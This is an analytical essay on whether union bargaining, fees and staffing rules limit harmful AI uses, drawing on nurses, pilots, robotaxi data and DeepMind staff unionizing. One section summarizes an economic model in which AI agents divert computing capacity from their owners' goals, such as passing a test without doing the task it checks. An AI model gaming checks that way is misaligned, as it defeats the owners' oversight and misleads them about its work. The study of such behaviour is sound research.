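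Another approach is to charge for AI where the product is sold instead of where it is made. *The AI Layoff Trap* suggests a tax at the border, like those governments have designed for carbon. The dockworkers' royalty on containers packed elsewhere worked this way. A similar rule for film would make a signatory streaming service pay the same fee on an AI-made film whether it buys the film or makes it. In the example, a fee of 40 per job would raise the unbound producer's cost from 60 to 100. US labor law restricts agreements that penalize an employer for doing business with non-union firms, so a union would have to defend such a fee as preserving its members' work.

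### Do US unions cover too few workers?

Marty Manley, a former union organizer and US labor official, argues in an essay for American Compass that traditional unions can do little about AI. They represent less than 6 percent of private-sector workers, down from a peak of about 35 percent in 1954. In finance, software and professional services, where AI can do much of the work, they represent less than 2 percent. Manley also argues that unionized companies avoid bargaining over technology because they fear falling behind rivals that don't have to bargain over it.

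The national figure matters less than coverage within each market. A film studio competes mainly with other large studios that have signed the same contract, while a unionized accounting firm would compete almost entirely with firms that have not. Manley accepts that unions have influenced technology where their contracts cover an industry's leading companies, citing Hollywood and the carmakers.

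US law lets a union bargain with many companies together if the employers agree, but the union cannot force them to. The AMPTP and the ports' employers' association, for example, both bargain for many companies. Manley overstates one obstacle in saying that the law lets unions bargain with only one company at a time.

Manley's main alternative for setting common standards is the wage board, on which representatives of workers, employers and the state set terms for a whole industry. New York has used one for fast food. A board could require notice or training when firms introduce AI, and no firm in the state could gain an advantage by refusing. This would work best for services that customers buy locally. A restaurant has to stay near its customers, but a company that edits video or answers calls can move to another state.

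## Do these rules slow risky uses of AI?

In the running example so far, only the firm and its workers could lose from AI, but AI can also hurt people outside their contract, such as patients, passengers and other road users. A rule that protects pay reduces that harm only where it makes the dangerous uses of AI unprofitable.

### What a fee on AI use lets through

Suppose a person does a job for 100, AI could do it for 60, and the person could move to other work at the same pay, so nobody loses wages. In use A, the AI works as well as the person and harms no one. In use B, the AI's work is worth 70 more to the firm than the person's, but it does 150 of harm to other people, which the firm does not pay for. The contract sets a fee on AI of 100 per job, equal to human pay.

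| | Use A | Use B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra value over a person's work | 0 | 70 |
| Harm to others | 0 | 150 |
| Firm's gain without the fee | 40 | 110 |
| Firm's gain with the fee | −60 | 10 |
| Gain to everyone together | 40 | −40 |

The fee blocks use A, which would have saved 40 and hurt nobody, but allows use B, because the firm still gains 10 after paying it. The firm gains more from B than from A, so any fee high enough to stop B also stops A, and any fee below 40 allows both. Stopping only B requires a charge based on the harm. If the firm had to pay for the 150 in harm itself, through lawsuits, insurance premiums or a tax, it would drop B and go ahead with A.

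A fee may still reduce harm unintentionally. Because it applies when AI replaces a worker, it gives the firm a reason to use AI as an aid and keep someone on the job who might notice a mistake. If the worker makes more dangerous mistakes than the AI, the fee increases harm.

Leakage is also more serious for harm than for pay. If a contract bans use B and a firm outside the contract takes over the work, the 150 of harm still occurs.

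### Can higher pay make installed AI riskier?

Pay could also affect what AI does after a firm installs it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that may divert part of a firm's computing capacity from the work its owner wants, for example to pass a test without doing the task it is meant to check. In the model, the more capacity the agents divert, the greater the chance of an economy-wide loss.

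In the model, wages limit how much capacity the agents divert because people and AI work together. When agents divert more, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make useful AI work more profitable, and since the agents also value the firm's profit, they divert less. Higher wages lead them to divert more.

A pay floor that kept wages from falling would weaken this restraint, but probably not by much. In one of Pinter's illustrations, the agents divert about 3 percent of capacity in the best of three possible outcomes. If the risk of a common loss rose from that point, his formulas imply that the agents' response would be less than 2 percent larger with a fixed wage than with a flexible one. The main model has no unions or pay floors, and its firms cannot produce without AI, so it does not show whether higher pay leads firms to adopt riskier systems.

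Pinter's results on checking the agents are more relevant to contracts. If every firm spends more on checking, wages rise and undo part of the benefit. But if firms together move a little money from AI capacity to checking, people can be better off. A rule requiring human review across a whole industry could have that effect if firms paid for the review by buying less AI.

### When workers will stop a hazard

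Bargaining can reduce harm when workers notice a danger before managers do, bear part of it themselves, and can stop the system or report it without losing their jobs.

Workers who bear only part of the harm from a risky use will often still agree to it. Suppose there is no fee, but the firm needs the workers' consent for use B, from which it gains 110. Use B causes 150 in harm, of which 60 falls on the workers. Any payment between 60 and 110 leaves both sides better off, so the firm goes ahead and other people bear the remaining 90. Self-interested workers would refuse every offer only if they bore more than 110 of the harm. Even pilots, who would die in a crash, may bear only a small share of the harm, since two pilots make up about 1 percent of the people on a plane carrying 200.

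A union that can trade away a safety rule may do so for less than the rule is worth to everyone else. Workers who refuse such a trade usually have other reasons to keep the rule, such as a professional duty or a license they could lose.

The clause also has to specify the hazard. It might let workers override the system, require a person to review its output, or halt it after an incident. Suppose a reviewer costs 25 per job, as in the earlier example of human review, and prevents 80 percent of the harm in use B. The firm's gain falls from 110 to 85 and the harm falls from 150 to 30, so the combined result is a gain of 55 instead of a loss of 40. The firm still goes ahead with use A, although review prevents no harm there.

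Review makes use B worthwhile only if it catches more than about 43 percent of the harm, and reviewers often defer to AI. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in *Radiology*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced group gave the correct rating only about 20 percent of the time and the most experienced about 45 percent. If reviewers of use B caught 20 percent of the harm, everyone together would be 35 worse off, and if they caught 45 percent, everyone together would be barely better off.

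A halt clause can limit harm even if some mistakes go unnoticed. If the firm uses B in ten jobs and has to stop after the third, the harm is 450 instead of 1,500. But somebody has to recognize the incident that triggers the halt, and the firm has to know which systems to switch off.

### Nurses and clinical AI

American nurses' unions have gone furthest in writing such clauses. National Nurses United's *Nurses and Patients' Bill of Rights* (2024) calls for a right to override AI when clinically appropriate, without threat of discipline. Mission Hospital in North Carolina agreed in 2024 not to use AI without union approval, according to the union's account in Healthcare Brew. Pat Kane, executive director of the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), writes that nurses at Northwell's South Shore hospital won the right to review AI before the hospital introduces it.

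Nurses report a problem that a right to override AI would address. In a survey that Healthcare Brew describes, 48 percent of respondents said automated reports often didn't match their own assessments, and 29 percent said they could not override the AI with their clinical judgment. A mismatch doesn't show whether the nurse or the report was right.

Research on alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, gives some support to both sides. Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported in 2021 that a widely used alert from the software company Epic missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, while flagging 18 percent of all hospitalized patients. Adams and colleagues studied a different system at five hospitals and reported in 2022 that patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than patients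 whose clinicians did not. The study was not randomized, so the clinicians who responded quickly may have differed in other ways. Nurses need to be free to ignore an alert as unreliable as Epic's, but ignoring alerts from the system Adams and colleagues studied may cost lives.

Breast screening in Sweden looks more like use A. In most European programs, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI randomized trial of more than 100,000 women used AI to decide which scans needed a second reader. Compared with having two readers for every scan, this approach cut the number of readings by 44 percent and found 29 percent more cancers. A staffing rule requiring two readers for every scan would have protected radiologists' work but left cancers undetected.

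The largest agreement on clinical AI lets workers advise on new systems but not stop them. Kaiser Permanente, a US health insurer and hospital operator, reached it in August 2025 with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its staff. *AI and Technology* (2025) promises "human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate", without defining when intervention is appropriate. A taskforce with five members from each side discusses new systems and makes recommendations. Its expected outcomes include "accelerated" implementation, so it is not meant to slow AI.

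*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes how the two sides arrived at that wording. The word "override" became contentious. Managers pointed out that the law already requires licensed clinicians to make the decisions and answer for them. Union members asked what this meant for experienced staff without a license, whose judgment the law doesn't protect. They also wanted workers to take part from the moment someone defines the problem a tool should solve. Managers worried about confidentiality and speed.

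The talks gave some evidence that workers notice hazards first. Union members described earlier tools that had added work or ignored frontline needs, which sometimes surprised the managers, few of whom worked in clinical operations. When the unions asked for a list of all the AI in use, managers said that making one might not be feasible. Workers can do little with a right to halt a system if nobody knows where it is running. Kochan had presented his own framework for worker involvement to both sides before the talks, so he was not a complete outsider.

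New York nurses won AI safeguards in February 2026 after a long strike. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association, describes the safeguards as the first at the hospitals involved. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a harsh critic of the union, reports that one agreement lets a nurse who disagrees with AI use clinical judgment but does not stop AI from eliminating nurses' jobs. Nurses at Montefiore, a Bronx hospital system, had joined the strike. By July, the union was accusing Montefiore of laying off 12 experienced nurses to replace them with AI software, according to the Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*. A Montefiore nurse on the union's executive committee said the layoffs violated the new contract.

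A nurse's right to override AI protects patients only while a nurse is there to use it, so it is hard to separate the risk to patients from the loss of nurses' jobs when assessing these clauses. No study appears to have compared patients' outcomes at hospitals with and without the clauses.

### Three pilots, two pilots, one pilot

Federal regulations require at least two pilots on US airliners. The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union, campaigns to keep that rule, as it once campaigned for a third crew member.

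By the 1970s, manufacturers had designed jets such as the Boeing 737 for two pilots, but the pilots' union wanted three. United Airlines flew its 737s with a third pilot, and pilots at Wien Air Alaska struck for nearly two years over the issue. In 1981 a task force appointed by President Reagan, whose findings the union had agreed to accept, concluded that two pilots could fly the new jets safely and that safety did not justify a third. Two-pilot jets became standard and airline accident rates kept falling for decades, so the third pilot had protected jobs without any clear benefit to passengers.

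That history is a reason to be skeptical of unions' safety arguments, but going from two pilots to one is different because a second pilot can land the plane if the first falls ill. Research commissioned by the European Union's aviation safety agency examined letting one pilot rest while the other flew alone at cruising altitude. It concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The concerns included sudden illness, grogginess on waking and the loss of cross-checking. Here the pilots' interest in jobs and the passengers' interest in safety seem to coincide.

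The 2015 Germanwings crash can support either side. A co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. He could do this because he was alone at the controls and because the aircraft's systems did not prevent a pilot from flying it into the ground.

Pilots' unions have also helped set up hazard-reporting programs. Under the Aviation Safety Action Programs, an airline, the Federal Aviation Administration and usually a union agree that crews can report errors and dangers largely without punishment. A committee with a member from each party decides what to do about each report. Such an agreement eliminates no jobs and would suit AI well because it gives managers information they would not otherwise get.

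### Drivers in trucks and robotaxis

The Teamsters, the main US truck drivers' union, have sought laws requiring a person in the cab. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained human operator in autonomous trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

The best crash data come from robotaxis. Kusano and colleagues, researchers at Waymo, compared the crash rates of the company's driverless cars over 56.7 million miles, through January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The driverless cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo has an interest in this result, but US regulators require it to report its crashes, so outsiders can check much of the data. A rule requiring a driver in each car would have cost passengers more and, on these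 figures, would have made them safer only if the driver prevented some of the remaining crashes.

The study provides less evidence about deaths. The US has roughly 1.25 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have been involved in about 0.7 deaths over the distance in the study. With so few deaths expected, even a record of none would have been weak evidence of a lower death rate.

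When the California bills were under debate, a temporary driver requirement was easier to defend for trucks than for taxis. A loaded truck on a highway travels faster than a city taxi, takes longer to stop and does more damage when it hits something, and driverless trucks had covered far fewer miles than driverless taxis. When the company Aurora began hauling freight in Texas without a driver in 2025, the truck's manufacturer asked within weeks for an observer in the driver's seat, though neither a union nor a state rule required it.

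Requiring a person in the cab does not guarantee safety. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. A better rule would specify what the person must do and how much driving one person can safely supervise.

The workers who see a hazard sometimes don't work for the firm using the AI. San Francisco's fire crews recorded dozens of cases in 2023 in which robotaxis interfered with emergency work, and the fire department opposed their expansion. State regulators approved the expansion in August. In October a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and the state suspended the company's driverless permits. The firefighters had no contract with Cruise and could not have bargained for a right to halt its cars.

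### Which rules come from bargaining

Unions get safety rules from employers in some industries and from governments in others.

| Rule | Where it comes from | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses may overrule AI, New York, 2026 | Bargaining | A hazard |
| No AI without union approval, Mission Hospital, 2024 | Bargaining | Any use, dangerous or not |
| Joint taskforce, Kaiser Permanente, 2025 | Bargaining | Nothing directly; it recommends |
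| Protected reports by flight crews | Agreement between airline, regulator and usually a union | A hazard |
| Two pilots on an airliner | Federal regulation that unions defend | Staffing |
| Operator in heavy driverless trucks, California | Union-backed bills, vetoed in 2023 and 2024 | Staffing |

Where the harm falls on the public, a law has two advantages over a union contract. It binds every firm, so the dangerous use cannot move to one without a union, and an employer cannot get the rule dropped by offering the union something in return at the next contract. But a law takes time to pass and change, while a union can use its contract to challenge a particular tool. Politico's journalists, for example, got two error-prone AI products shut down under a clause that required human oversight.

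Neither route ensures that a rule targets the danger. The two staffing rules in the table save jobs whether or not the workers they require would prevent accidents. When unions back such a rule, a regulator should ask them for the same evidence it would demand from a company that wanted to remove the rule.

### Bargaining inside AI laboratories

Some people who build AI want to bargain over what their employer lets customers do with it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. Google did not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It dropped that commitment in February 2025, and the employees had no contract with the company to enforce it.

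In May 2026, after Google signed a new deal with the Pentagon, British staff at Google DeepMind began a campaign for what would be the first union at a leading AI developer (Nolan 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). They want a contract that lets them refuse, for ethical reasons, to work on projects such as technology that would let armies automate killing or governments spy on civilians. Much of the motivation came from the Israeli military's use of the company's technology in Gaza, according to Steinhorn (2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*).

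DeepMind declined to recognize the unions voluntarily for bargaining on "pay, hours and holiday" but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks failed. On November 12, the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that rules on union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Recognition would cover about 1,000 staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED report. The company says it has acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. On December 1, Steinhorn gave the number as 1,200 and said a vote was coming soon, but the committee does not appear to have ordered one.

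Winning the vote may not settle what the union can bargain over. Management argues that talks would cover only matters such as holiday pay and hours, and British law supports much of that position. When the committee imposes recognition, the employer must bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but other subjects need the employer's agreement. The two sides might be able to add a personal right to refuse a project as a working condition. A ban on military customers would be a business decision, the kind employers most want to control.

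An individual right to refuse may also do little to stop a project, just as an extra's refusal to consent to a replica rarely stops a film. The right would matter more in a specialty with only twelve qualified people, where three refusals would stop a project that needs ten of them.

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had supported the union, resigned instead. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she was objecting to the company's current military contracts, not acting on fears of an AI apocalypse. She said the contracts lacked the necessary human oversight of automated decisions to kill. The company lost her knowledge, but her resignation did not stop the work. She also made public a clause in DeepMind's employment contracts that bars researchers from disparaging the company for life. Steinhorn reports that the company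 is now looking to amend it. That change could do more for safety than a right to refuse, because staff who are barred from criticizing the company cannot easily report a hazard.

The DeepMind staff see how the technology develops before outsiders do, but the people a weapon might harm are outside the company. The staff make their demands out of conscience, and they have bargaining power because they are hard to replace. Steinhorn's sources say the laboratory worries about losing researchers and has had no layoffs in years. They want a union now, before companies are able to claim that AI can replace researchers too. If AI could replace them, management would have the same fallback as the firm in the running example.

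### Job loss as a risk

Losing work to AI can harm people's health, families and towns as well as their pay, so slowing adoption may be worthwhile even when the technology itself is safe. A delay helps if people use the time to find other work, but it also means going without what the AI would have produced in the meantime.

Suppose the firm in the running example has a four-year contract and ten workers who each earn 25 per year. If the firm replaced them tomorrow, they could earn only 10 each for the year it would take to find jobs as good as their old ones, so together they would lose 150. A year's notice avoids this loss by letting them search while on full pay. But if the system will be out of date four years from now, whenever the firm installs it, waiting a year means giving up 175 of savings. It would be cheaper for the firm to pay the workers 150 and install the AI immediately.

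Delay makes more sense when many firms replace people at the same time. If competition among displaced workers lengthened the job search to three years, the ten workers would lose 450. A one-year delay that cut the search to one year would save them 300 and still cost the firm 175. One firm's notice clause could not achieve that, because its workers would still compete with those displaced by other firms. It would require a rule covering many employers or a staggered schedule of adoption.

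Delay also affects the people who would benefit from AI. If Swedish radiologists had kept working under the old screening method for two more years, screening during that time would not have found the additional cancers that AI helped to find. Retraining or paying the radiologists would protect them without delaying the use of AI.
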